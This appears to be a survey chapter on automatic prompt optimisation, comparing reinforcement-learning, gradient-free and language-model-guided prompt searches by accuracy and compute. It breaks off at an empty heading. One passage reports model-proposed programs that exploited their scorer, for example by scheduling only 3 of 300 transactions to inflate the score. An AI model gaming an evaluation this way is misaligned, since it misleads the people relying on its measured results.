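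Gradient search is harder when the target model generates text, because the model chooses its output one token at a time and a backward pass can't differentiate through those choices. The 2019 trigger search avoided this problem by raising the probability of texts that the researchers had written in advance, which works only if someone knows what the output should look like. Many different programs may be correct for the same coding task, so *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to choose edits to a programming prompt and bases the reward on whether the resulting code passes its tests.

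### How RLPrompt works

RLPrompt, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses distilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million weights, as its policy. Those weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small network inserted between the model's final vector and its output layer. This network has one hidden layer and 3.1 million weights. For classification, the policy starts from the word "classification" and generates two or five tokens, sampling each from the 256 most probable. After training, it generates the final prompt by taking the most probable token each time, and the user can then discard the policy.

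#### Soft Q-learning

RLPrompt doesn't use the plain score-function gradient. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) explain why that gradient works poorly for text in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*. An untrained policy writes mostly gibberish that earns no reward, so it learns little from its samples, and the reward arrives only after the last token.

Their alternative gives a new meaning to the scores that a language model computes before softmax. Let Q(s, a) be the score for adding token a to the partial prompt s. Soft Q-learning treats it as the best future reward available after adding a, plus a bonus for keeping later choices varied. The value of the partial prompt is then V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). If s_t is the partial prompt before token t and the rewards are not discounted, an ideal policy satisfies

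V(s_t) = R(z) − Σ_{l=t}^{T} log π(z_l | s_l)

for every prompt and every position. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, so the final reward directly informs the scores at each position. Guo and colleagues compute V with a slowly updated copy of the policy and treat it as a constant. The gradient is therefore again a number multiplied by ∇ log π, and the reward appears only in the number.

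Applied at the first position, the equation implies that the ideal policy generates each prompt with probability proportional to exp R(z). A prompt whose reward is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as likely. The policy therefore keeps trying several good prompts instead of settling on one too early. In early tests, Deng and colleagues found that soft Q-learning often did better than common score-function methods.

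#### Making rewards comparable

Some inputs are easier than others. Suppose two prompts score 94 and 90 on an easy sentence, and 24 and 20 on a hard one. The raw rewards mostly reflect the sentence. RLPrompt therefore compares prompts on the same input x:

normalised reward = (R_x(z) − mean of R_x) / (standard deviation of R_x)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the prompts tried on x. In the example, the better prompt now gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 on both sentences. The subtracted mean also serves as a baseline.

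Deng and colleagues tested normalisation on text style transfer, where the target model, here distilGPT-2, rewrites negative reviews as positive ones or the reverse. They ran five training runs with normalisation and five without. The normalised runs reached higher rewards and improved more steadily. Training without normalisation easily collapsed under the original settings, so for the runs without it they rescaled the rewards from the range 50 to 100 to the range −50 to 50. This rescaling acts as a crude baseline, so the test probably understates how much normalisation helps.

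#### Discouraging one-sided prompts

A badly chosen reward can favour a prompt that always produces the same answer. Suppose half the reviews are positive. Prompt A makes the model give "great" a probability of 0.9 and "terrible" a probability of 0 for every review. Prompt B makes it give the right word a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.04. If the reward is the probability of the correct word, A averages 0.45 and B only 0.1, although B classifies every review correctly.

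RLPrompt instead uses the gap between the correct label's probability and the highest probability of any other label. It multiplies the gap by 200 when the answer is right and by 180 when it is wrong. Prompt A now earns 180 on positive reviews and −162 on negative ones, for an average of 9, while B earns 12. B's lead in this example comes from the subtraction. The larger multiplier for right answers helps A a little, since A would average zero if the multipliers were equal. However, across five runs on each of two datasets, Deng and colleagues found that the piecewise reward led to strong prompts more consistently than a version without the piecewise part.

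#### Rewards for generated text

For style transfer, the reward is the sum of two scores computed by other models, one for preserving the review's content and one for having the right sentiment. With GPT-2 XL as the target, RLPrompt's prompts averaged 61.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency. Three hand-written prompts averaged 53.4, and random tokens averaged 34.7. But the best hand-written prompt scored 62.3, so trying a few sensible wordings worked as well on this task as training a policy.

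### The few-shot comparison with AutoPrompt

Deng and colleagues also compared RLPrompt with other methods on RoBERTa-large, with 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. The seven main datasets cover sentiment and news topics. Three of the four additional datasets have 6 to 14 classes. One of the baselines, GrIPS, edits written instructions without gradients.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Average, seven datasets | Average, four additional datasets |
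|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 75.0% | 65.7% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Hand-written prompt | 82.8% | 76.9% | 68.6% | 40.2% |
| Soft prompt | 73.8% | 82.6% | 69.2% | 66.6% |
| GrIPS | 87.1% | 65.4% | 69.4% | 32.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.6% | 84.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| RLPrompt, 5 tokens | 92.5% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 68.0% |

On the seven main datasets, AutoPrompt did worse than an unoptimised prompt. It beat the hand-written prompts and GrIPS on the additional datasets, but RLPrompt was ahead there too, by about 14 points.

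AutoPrompt's 75.0% accuracy on SST-2 is far below the 91.4% that Shin and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. They had about 67,000 training sentences, while Deng and colleagues gave the search 32. Shin and colleagues also tuned the settings and used up to five label tokens per answer, whereas Deng and colleagues used one fixed label token, such as "great". Extra label tokens alone had added about 10 points for RoBERTa, so this difference could explain much of the drop. The small sample also matters, because a search that tests many tokens on 32 sentences can easily find one that suits only those sentences. AutoPrompt's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across runs, compared with 0.8 for RLPrompt.

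The comparison therefore shows that AutoPrompt is unreliable with fixed label tokens and very little data, not that rewards guide a search better than gradients do. In a comparison by Wang, Wang and Shang, GCG used the same number of examples and scored more than 10 points higher than AutoPrompt did here on both SST-2 and AG News. Their target was GPT-2 Large, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the weakness comes from AutoPrompt's particular search method.

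### What RLPrompt's training costs

For five-token prompts, RLPrompt trains for 12,000 steps and tests 16 prompts at each step, or 192,000 prompts in total. Each reward is an average over all the training examples, so a task with 32 examples takes about 6.1 million forward passes through the target, each on one text. The backward passes run only through the policy, which has fewer weights than the target and processes a few tokens per prompt, so they account for well under 1% of the arithmetic. A run with RoBERTa-large took about four hours on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer GPU.

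With 32 examples, an AutoPrompt step takes as much arithmetic as 384 single-text forward passes for ten candidates and 3,264 for a hundred. One RLPrompt run therefore takes as much computation as 16,000 AutoPrompt steps with ten candidates or about 1,900 with a hundred. AutoPrompt's published example for sentiment uses 180 steps with a hundred candidates, so the same computation would allow ten such searches from different starting points. Deng and colleagues give AutoPrompt's prompt length and batch size but not its number of steps, so we can't tell from the accuracy table which method makes better use of computation.

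RLPrompt never runs a backward pass through the target model, so it needs less memory and no access to the model's gradients. But its millions of queries are expensive when someone else owns the model. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, put the price of running 10,000 sentences through GPT-3 Davinci, then OpenAI's largest model, at $6. At that rate, one RLPrompt run would have cost about $3,700.

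### A policy without a neural network

Diao and colleagues designed their own method, BDPL, for paid interfaces and limited it to 8,000 calls. Its policy is just a list of probabilities for each prompt position, with no network to connect the positions. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw several complete prompts by sampling a token for every position from that position's list.
2. Send each prompt to the target with a batch of examples and compute its loss.
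3. Subtract the average loss of these prompts, which serves as the baseline.
4. Use the score-function gradient to lower the probability of tokens from prompts with above-average loss and raise the probability of tokens from the others.
5. Adjust each list so that its probabilities are not negative and add up to 1.

The prompts have 50 positions, and each list contains only about 100 candidates, which are words and phrases from the training texts. Diao and colleagues found that training became unstable or diverged with much longer lists, so they kept the lists between 50 and 200 candidates long. The formula helps explain why, because the slope of log p is 1/p when the policy samples a token with probability p. If all candidates are equally likely, this multiplies the difference in loss by 100 for a list of 100 candidates and by 50,000 for a full vocabulary of 50,000.

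Diao and colleagues compared the methods on RoBERTa-large, using eleven datasets with few training examples. The average scores, which combine accuracy with other task-specific measures, were 45.8 for BDPL, 43.3 for RLPrompt, 40.8 for AutoPrompt and 36.4 for hand-written prompts. AutoPrompt trailed RLPrompt by much less than in the earlier comparison, and beat it on four datasets. One possible reason is the limit of 8,000 calls, which even at 16 texts per call would allow only about 2% of the evaluations in a normal RLPrompt run.

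BDPL also worked on GPT-3, whose gradients only OpenAI could compute. On the Davinci model, it raised the average score from 44.0 with hand-written prompts to 55.0, close to the 57.2 from fine-tuning. Training and testing cost $161.50 with BDPL and $423.20 with fine-tuning.

### Language models that write instructions

Recent policies are full language models that write paragraphs of instructions. Many train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of prompts and uses their average reward as the baseline. Some methods also give the policy feedback beyond the numerical reward. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) adds written criticism from another model, partly because rewards alone give an untrained policy too little information to learn from.

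#### When the reward is mostly noise

A modern target usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, studied when this randomness hides the effect of the prompt. Suppose N prompts each get M answers to one question, and prompt n has a true success rate of p_n. The variance of the measured success rates is, on average,

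(N−1)/N² · Σ_n p_n(1 − p_n)/M + (1/N) · Σ_n (p_n − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the true rates. The part with M is noise from sampling answers, and the rest reflects real differences between the prompts. If the target has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems and answers each once, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A prompt that is better by 2 points would be very hard to detect.

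Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as both policy and target. They trained on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Wording matters a great deal for following instructions, and accuracy on new IFBench tasks rose from 35.0% to 39.5%. Training on AIME, where the noise was larger than the differences between prompts, produced almost no improvement.

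Different mathematics problems favoured different prompts, so averaging over more problems made the prompts' scores more similar, even though it would normally help by reducing noise. Gao and colleagues instead trained on the two problems for which the choice of prompt mattered most. On the 2025 competition, the resulting prompt reached 54.0%, compared with 47.0% for the original model and 47.2% for training on all 30 problems. Another highly ranked pair reached only 50.1%, and training on a single problem produced prompts that helped little on new problems or made results worse. On IFBench, too, using fewer examples lowered accuracy on new tasks.

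Collecting these rewards took about 1,400 seconds per step with two answers per question, so the experiments' three-day limit on four H100 GPUs would allow fewer than 200 steps. RLPrompt ran for 12,000 steps, but its target model only filled in one word.

#### Learning from the target's mistakes

A policy can write better-informed prompts if it sees the target's mistakes. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to read ten of the target's attempts, along with its reasoning and the correct answers, and write one prompt for the whole task. The reward was the target's accuracy on those ten questions with the new prompt. Like Gao and colleagues, they trained only on questions where the prompt made a difference, which removed up to half of the training data.

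The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table shows its accuracy on puzzles (Enigmata), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and planning problems (PlanBench) with prompts from different writers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, much larger commercial models from 2026, received the same instructions as the trained policy.

| Prompt writer | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
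|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

Training more than doubled the improvement over the basic prompt on every benchmark. Each run tried 12,800 prompts and took 9 to 14 hours on five Nvidia B200 GPUs. Singhal and colleagues also compared the policy with GEPA, a gradient-free method that used GPT-5.6 Sol to revise prompts. The trained policy did better on the first two benchmarks, but GEPA did better on PlanBench, scoring 50.8%. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested a gradient-guided token search, so their results don't show how one would perform on these tasks.

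The trained policy was less useful with other target models and on other tasks. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, by 12.3 points on average. They raised GPT-5 nano's accuracy by only 1.2 points and lowered that of three other models by 1.7 to 3.4 points. On a logic benchmark that none of the policies had trained on, the three trained versions scored between 53.0% and 54.4%, compared with 50.0% for the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts reached 59.6% there without special training, and GEPA, which could search for a prompt on that benchmark, reached 65.5%.

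## Searching without gradients: edits, evolution and language models as proposers

Gradient-free search uses neither gradients nor a trained policy. Like greedy token search, it repeatedly tests changed prompts on examples and keeps the best, but it generates the candidates differently. Methods range from making random edits to giving a language model the target model's mistakes and asking it for new prompts.

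### Editing phrases

*GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) starts from an instruction written for people. A parser splits the instruction into phrases, and each candidate gets one random edit that deletes a phrase, swaps two, paraphrases one, or restores one deleted earlier. Each round tests five candidates on 100 labelled examples, and the best one replaces the current instruction only if it scores higher. A search runs for at most ten rounds, or about 5,000 calls to the target model.

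The score is

score = (balanced accuracy) + 10 · H

Balanced accuracy counts every class equally, and H is the entropy of the predicted labels, which is higher when the predictions vary more. Both terms discourage prompts that always produce the same answer, which is a weakness of AutoPrompt's fact prompts.

On eight two-class tasks, GrIPS raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 XL from 49.5% to 58.9%. It also improved two InstructGPT models, early OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, raising the smaller from 55.8% to 60.1% and the larger from 63.7% to 66.1%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 59.8%, which only the larger InstructGPT model clearly beat. One run over all eight tasks with that model cost $125–175.

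Some helpful edits made no sense. For example, GPT-2 XL became more accurate at sorting tweets into positive and negative after edits removed all mention of the two categories from the instruction and left it ending with the stray word "There".

Prasad and colleagues also compared GrIPS with gradient-based training on GPT-2 XL, using smaller test sets. GrIPS reached 53.7%, or 56.5% with a beam of five. Fine-tuning reached 55.9%, and prefix-tuning, which trains free vectors inside the model, reached 53.3%. They expect GrIPS to beat AutoPrompt as well, because free vectors can do at least as well as real tokens. But this reasoning holds only if training finds good vectors, and they didn't run AutoPrompt. Deng and colleagues later compared the two methods, and each scored higher on some datasets.

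### Asking a language model for instructions

GrIPS can trim and rearrange an instruction but can't add new information to it. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model write whole instructions. Their method, APE, gives the model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced them. APE samples about 50 instructions, scores each on training examples and returns the best. To reduce model calls, it first tests every instruction on a small sample, then tests only the promising ones on more examples.

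With InstructGPT as both proposer and target, APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks in one collection. Averaged over the middle half of the results, it scored 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human instructions. APE also improved on "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt for arithmetic problems. It found a version beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way" that raised accuracy on one set of problems from 78.7% to 82.0%.

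Testing more proposals helped, but with diminishing returns, and 64 were enough to reach human-level performance. Zhou and colleagues also tried generating and testing variations on the best instructions. This raised the average quality of the candidates, but the best one usually stayed about the same, so they made a single round of sampling their default.

They also compared two ways of scoring an instruction on a few examples. Accuracy predicted performance on new examples better than the log probability of the correct answer did. Gradient search has to use the log probability, or something like it, to rank its tokens.

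### Criticising the prompt before rewriting it

APE's proposer sees correct answers but not the target's mistakes. ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced, bases its changes on them:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt might have caused them. Repeat for other groups of errors.
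3. For each reason, ask the model to rewrite the prompt so as to fix the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new prompt.
5. Pick eight of the resulting candidates at random, score them, and keep the best four prompts for the next round.

After the first round, ProTeGi has four prompts to improve, which gives 32 candidates. At 12 to 50 scoring calls per candidate, a round takes roughly 400 to 1,600 calls, and the search runs for six rounds. To use these calls efficiently, ProTeGi treats scoring as a bandit problem, testing promising candidates more than poor ones. RLPrompt needed millions of evaluations, although its policy started with no ability to write useful prompts.

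Pryzant and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. On average, it improved the F1 score by 15.3% over the starting prompt. It did 3.9% better than APE-style sampling and 8.2% better than phrase edits chosen by reinforcement learning. Repeated rounds helped modestly. On three tasks, the search scored 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 with them, and 0.80, 0.63 and 0.87 without them.

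Simple edits can work better than criticism. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation*, Dyagin, Kulin and colleagues (2025) tested both on a small instruction-following model. GrIPS, which uses simple edits, had a higher average score on classification than ProTeGi, which uses criticism.

### Evolution guided by failures

Newer methods optimise systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. For instance, the model might write a search query in one call, summarise the results in another and answer the question in a third.

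*GEPA* (2025) combines written criticism with evolution. It runs the system on a few examples and records what happened, including the model's reasoning and tool use. A language model reads these records, identifies what went wrong and proposes a new version of a prompt, which GEPA then tests. GEPA keeps a Pareto frontier, a set of attempts that no other attempt beats in every respect, and combines lessons from them. A prompt that handles a few difficult cases well can therefore contribute even if another has a higher average score.

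In the paper's experiments, GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning with GRPO, which used 24,000 runs of the system. It also beat MIPROv2 by more than 10%. MIPROv2 searches for a combination of instructions and worked examples using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to choose the next test. However, the policy that Singhal and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning beat GEPA on two of three benchmarks.

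### Why a textual gradient is not a derivative

Pryzant and colleagues call the written criticisms "gradients" because, in their analogy, a criticism describes a direction that makes the prompt worse, and the rewrite moves the prompt the opposite way. *TextGrad* (2024) extends the analogy to backpropagation. It treats a system of several calls as a graph and works backwards from the final result. At each step, a language model writes feedback on an earlier piece of text, based on how the system used it to produce a later text and on the feedback already collected for that later text.

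The backward pass computes a derivative from the target model's arithmetic by applying the chain rule, which is exact, layer by layer. Anyone who differentiates the same loss at the same prompt gets the same numbers, and a small enough step against a nonzero gradient always lowers the loss. Because the gradient has a magnitude as well as a direction, a single gradient can be used to estimate the change in loss for all 50,000 possible replacements of a token.

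Unlike a gradient, a written criticism is a language model's guess about what went wrong, and a second sample may identify a different problem. It provides no scores for ranking possible replacements and no step size, so Pryzant and colleagues leave the amount of rewriting to the model. When TextGrad passes feedback from one call to an earlier one, it adds a second guess to the first.

Criticism can still be as useful as a derivative. The derivative's guarantee holds only for small steps, so it is little help in predicting the effect of swapping a token, let alone rewriting a paragraph. Criticism can also suggest changes that no single token swap could make, such as adding a missing definition. Whether the search uses criticism or derivatives, it still has to test its candidates.

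### Testing the metaphor

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criticism behaves like a gradient in practice, which would make "gradient" a good description. The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each search used 30 training questions in batches of three, and each version of the search ran both without and with validation. Without validation, the search adopted every new prompt untested, as ordinary gradient descent does, and ran 30 times per task. With validation, it generated three prompts per step and accepted the best only if it did better on 50 validation questions. These searches ran only five times because they used so many tokens.

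One experiment replaced the sequence of criticism, feedback and rewriting with a single request for a better prompt. The sequence did significantly better only on the liar puzzles, in the version without validation. On arithmetic, the single request may have done better.

Another experiment trained the prompt search on wrong answers. A true gradient would then push the prompt towards errors, but Melcer and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy on any task. Leaving the answers out altogether lowered accuracy on the liar puzzles, though not on the other two tasks.

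They also ran the search for 100 steps on the same 30 questions. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. Gradient training on so little data would normally keep raising accuracy on the training questions while accuracy on new ones stayed flat or fell. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the search didn't find a prompt that made the model reproduce them.

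Melcer and colleagues think that these searches mostly find general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short. That would explain why wrong answers do so little harm. Simply asking for a better prompt, without using any data, helped on the science questions and the arithmetic, although feedback from examples often helped more.

In one case, incorrect feedback improved the prompt. Some liar puzzles have no definite answer for one of the characters, so "unknown" is correct. Feedback generated by a language model wrongly described one such puzzle as having a definite solution. The next prompt included a claim that these puzzles always have definite answers and an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early. Accuracy rose because the model being prompted had been answering "unknown" far too often.

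#### What a defender can answer

Melcer and colleagues don't dispute that the methods usually work, and none of them depends on the analogy being exact. The study used only one model and one implementation. With 30 runs per version, it had a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, but with five runs the chance was 12%. Its results provide little evidence about searches that use validation, as ProTeGi and GEPA do.

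In the test of repeated training, the search may instead have failed to memorise the 30 answers because of how the language model writes prompts, even if the feedback contained the information. A long prompt could list the answers, but a language model asked to improve an instruction tends to write general advice.

Other experiments suggest that the content of the feedback can matter. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the call responsible for each failure in a system with several prompts. It adds a hint, based on the correct answer, to one prompt at a time, starting with the last, until the system gets the example right. A language model then compares the responsible call's original output with its corrected one and describes how the prompt should change. The method groups similar descriptions and turns each group into one general piece of advice.

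On multi-document questions, choosing the prompt this way raised accuracy from 67.9% to 69.3%, and basing the criticism on the corrected output raised it to 70.9%. On a privacy task, the same two steps raised the score from 85.7% to 89.6% and then to 92.2%. More precise feedback therefore led to better prompts, although the feedback still isn't a derivative.

### What the searches cost on current models

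Chu and colleagues also measured how much computation four methods used, including their own, AgentGrad. The benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that need several documents), HoVer (checking claims), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing private information), IFBench (following precise instructions) and MATH. Every method had the same limit on how many times it could run the system, which ranged from about 2,200 to 6,900 depending on the benchmark. The same model, either GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-8B, did the task and wrote the new prompts. Token counts include input and output, and gains are in percentage points over the original prompts.

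| | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | AgentGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | | | | |
| Tokens, HotpotQA | 52.5 million | 98.6 million | 40.7 million | 28.0 million |
| Tokens, HoVer | 107.9 million | 161.8 million | 53.4 million | 43.6 million |
| Tokens, PUPA | 26.0 million | 24.2 million | 25.0 million | 16.8 million |
| Tokens, IFBench | 32.8 million | 31.4 million | 16.5 million | 13.6 million |
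| Tokens, MATH | 66.9 million | 14.7 million | 22.2 million | 13.4 million |
| Average cost | $54.54 | $96.82 | $34.73 | $27.14 |
| Average gain | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Average operations | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Average gain | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |

The averages include some failures. With GPT-5-mini, TextGrad scored exactly the same as the original prompts on IFBench and MATH. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA lowered accuracy on IFBench from 40.8% to 37.5%.

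How much computation a search needs also depends on the model. On MATH, TextGrad used fewer tokens than GEPA with GPT-5-mini, but with Qwen3-8B it used more operations than any other method.

For comparison, an AutoPrompt-style search on an 8-billion-parameter model, with ten candidates per step, 2,000 tokens per batch and 1,000 steps, would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. GEPA's average is almost the same. With a hundred candidates, the token search would take about eight times as much. So searching with a language model doesn't necessarily save compute, even though it has no backward pass. These figures don't show which search would find the better prompt, since the token search scores one label per text, while the other systems generate long answers.

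### Comparing searches at equal token cost

Methods given the same number of runs can use very different amounts of computation. In the table, TextGrad used about twice as many tokens as GEPA on average. Chu and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-5-mini comparison with a fixed token budget, equal to the number AgentGrad had used on each benchmark. The average gain fell from 9.2 to 8.5 points for GEPA, from 5.7 to 4.4 for MIPROv2 and from 6.3 to 3.6 for TextGrad. AgentGrad's lead grew, although the comparison doesn't show what would happen with a larger budget.

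Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, make the general case for counting tokens. They studied searches for computer programs, not prompts, but the loop is the same. A language model proposes a change, a scorer tests it and the search keeps the best. Across 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, a proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task. On one task, one method used 1.9 times as much computation as another for the same number of proposals.

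The difference was larger between evolution and independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, mainly because the request includes the current program and some earlier ones. With the same number of tokens, sampling can therefore make about six times as many attempts. Evolution then did better by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on a geometry task called the Heilbronn triangle problem, it did better by 23–28%.

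Part of the correction came from removing programs that exploited the scorer. One had scored five times the baseline on a scheduling task by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. The remaining results may slightly understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising when the comparison ended.

The same problem could affect prompt searches. A request to revise a prompt includes the prompt and records of its failures, so it uses more tokens than a request for a fresh instruction. Zhou and colleagues found that later rounds added little, which also suggests this problem, though they used much older models. Chu and colleagues' comparison doesn't resolve the question, because it has no baseline that uses the whole token budget for independently written prompts.

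### How the two kinds of search compare

The clearest difference from gradient search is that GrIPS, APE, ProTeGi and GEPA need only the target model's answers, so they work with closed models and fast inference engines, where gradient search can't run.

Both kinds of search need examples for scoring, but a search that starts from a sensible instruction can work with fewer. AutoPrompt was unreliable with 32 labelled sentences. Melcer and colleagues' searches used 30 training questions, or 80 including validation. GrIPS still improved accuracy by 1 point with 20 examples, compared with about 4 points with 100.

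A language model usually writes prompts that people can read, unlike AutoPrompt's strings of unrelated words, so a reader could notice that the rule about "unknown" in the liar puzzles was false. But the prompts can get very long. AgentGrad turned a one-line instruction for summarising passages into a page of numbered rules.

Gradient search explores more of the vocabulary because it ranks every token at a position, including ones no writer would think of. A language model proposes only text to which it assigns high probability, and GrIPS can use little beyond the original instruction and paraphrases of it. But a rewrite can change many words at once, which lets it escape a local minimum where no single token swap would help. Neither source covers every useful candidate. Cardoso and colleagues found that tokens from a model's predictions improved prompts despite poor gradient ranks.

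AutoPrompt could work with BERT because gradient search doesn't require a model that writes well. The other searches depend on a capable proposer. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models wrote better instructions on average, although small ones produced some good instructions given enough attempts. Chu and colleagues warn that AgentGrad may be less stable when a weak model writes the criticism. This dependence is less of a problem now than in 2022, because even inexpensive models can diagnose errors and write detailed instructions.

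Nobody seems to have compared a gradient-guided token search with GEPA or a similar method on the same task at equal compute. In the closest test, Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG and a forward-only beam search the same amount of time, but they were looking for prompts that activate a feature. Claims that either approach uses compute more efficiently on ordinary tasks therefore rest on indirect evidence.

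### Gradients choose the place, a language model the words

The two approaches can also be combined. GreaTer, a method from 2025, uses gradients to optimise a prompt one token at a time, but takes its replacement tokens from a language model's predictions, which keeps the text fairly natural. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) introduced GradPO, which uses the gradient to choose where to edit and changes whole phrases.

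GradPO runs a backward pass to get the gradient at every token of the prompt. A large gradient means the loss is sensitive to small changes there, so the method groups neighbouring tokens with large gradients into phrases. The target model then generates replacements for each phrase. A beam search combines the replacements and keeps the prompts with the lowest loss, which includes a penalty for unnatural text. Unlike AutoPrompt, GradPO doesn't use the linear estimate to rank replacements. The size of a gradient shows where the model is sensitive, but not whether any available wording would be better.

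Chakma and colleagues used GradPO to refine prompts that other searches had already improved. The task was to decide which of five relations, if any, a sentence expresses, given one example of each. The table shows Qwen3-4B's F1 scores on one dataset, FS-TACRED, where the original prompt scored 24.0. The first search, RPO, rewrites the prompt using criticism of successes and failures. LPO refines a prompt without gradients by having a language model choose which phrases to rewrite.

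| One round of refinement | After 5 rounds of RPO | After 10 rounds of RPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| GreaTer | 25.9 | 28.8 |
| LPO | 24.8 | 31.9 |
| GradPO | 29.0 | 28.9 |

After five rounds of RPO, adding one round of GradPO helped slightly more than adding five more rounds of RPO. GradPO improved 14 of 19 prompts taken from three kinds of initial search, two models and two datasets, while LPO and GreaTer improved 8 each. But the highest score in the table came from LPO, which doesn't use gradients. On the other dataset, with Gemma3-4B, LPO raised one prompt's score from 30.3 to 37.5, while GradPO raised it only to 32.7.

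GradPO also tested more candidates than GreaTer, which may explain some of its advantage. In the largest setting, it tried 105 prompts per round on up to 220 examples, or 23,100 forward passes, compared with 5,500 for GreaTer's 25 prompts. For both methods, checking the five best prompts on validation data took another 225,000 passes, so the search was a small part of the total.

The main comparison applies GradPO and GreaTer only to prompts that a language-model search has already improved. It therefore shows that adding a gradient step often helps, but not how much better the combination is than gradient editing alone.

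## Unreadable prompts and their transfer to other models

AutoPrompt reached 91.4% accuracy on film reviews with RoBERTa, and the best prompt it found was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Token searches usually return strings like this, which nobody would write as an instruction, so it is hard to tell why a prompt works or whether it will work on another model.

### Why the search returns gibberish

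The search lowers the loss on the task, which doesn't reward grammar. Sentences are also extremely rare among all possible token sequences. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, gives a rough idea of how rare. A perplexity of 40 means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 40 equally likely ones. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports measurements on 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, that imply a typical perplexity of about 40. That suggests around 40¹² ordinary sequences of this length among 50,000¹² possible ones, or one in 10³⁷.

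The gradient can't be the only cause, because RLPrompt never uses the target model's gradient and also returns gibberish. One of its prompts for rewriting reviews was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Deng and colleagues report that these prompts had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would yield a perplexity of only about 50,000, so GPT-2 assigned these prompts a lower probability than a uniform guess would.

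### What effective prompts have in common

A classification prompt can work without describing the task. Shi and colleagues noticed that the prompts FluentPrompt found for GPT-2 Large commonly contain words about the right subject, such as "atmosphere" and "dialogue" for films, and correct the model's bias towards one of the label tokens. If a model tends to answer "positive" whatever the review, a prompt containing "disappointing" can offset this.

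Shi and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with a neutral text, "This is a movie review", and calculating the entropy of the label probabilities. Prompts that gave the labels more even probabilities also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on the three tasks.

They then searched for prompts with these two properties without using any labels in the loss. Average accuracy was 88.2% on film reviews, 85.3% on Amazon reviews and 68.0% on news topics, compared with 87.5%, 85.2% and 73.3% for the search with labels. For the two review tasks, a suitable subject and balanced labels therefore seem to account for nearly all of what the search with labels achieves.

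### Which tokens matter

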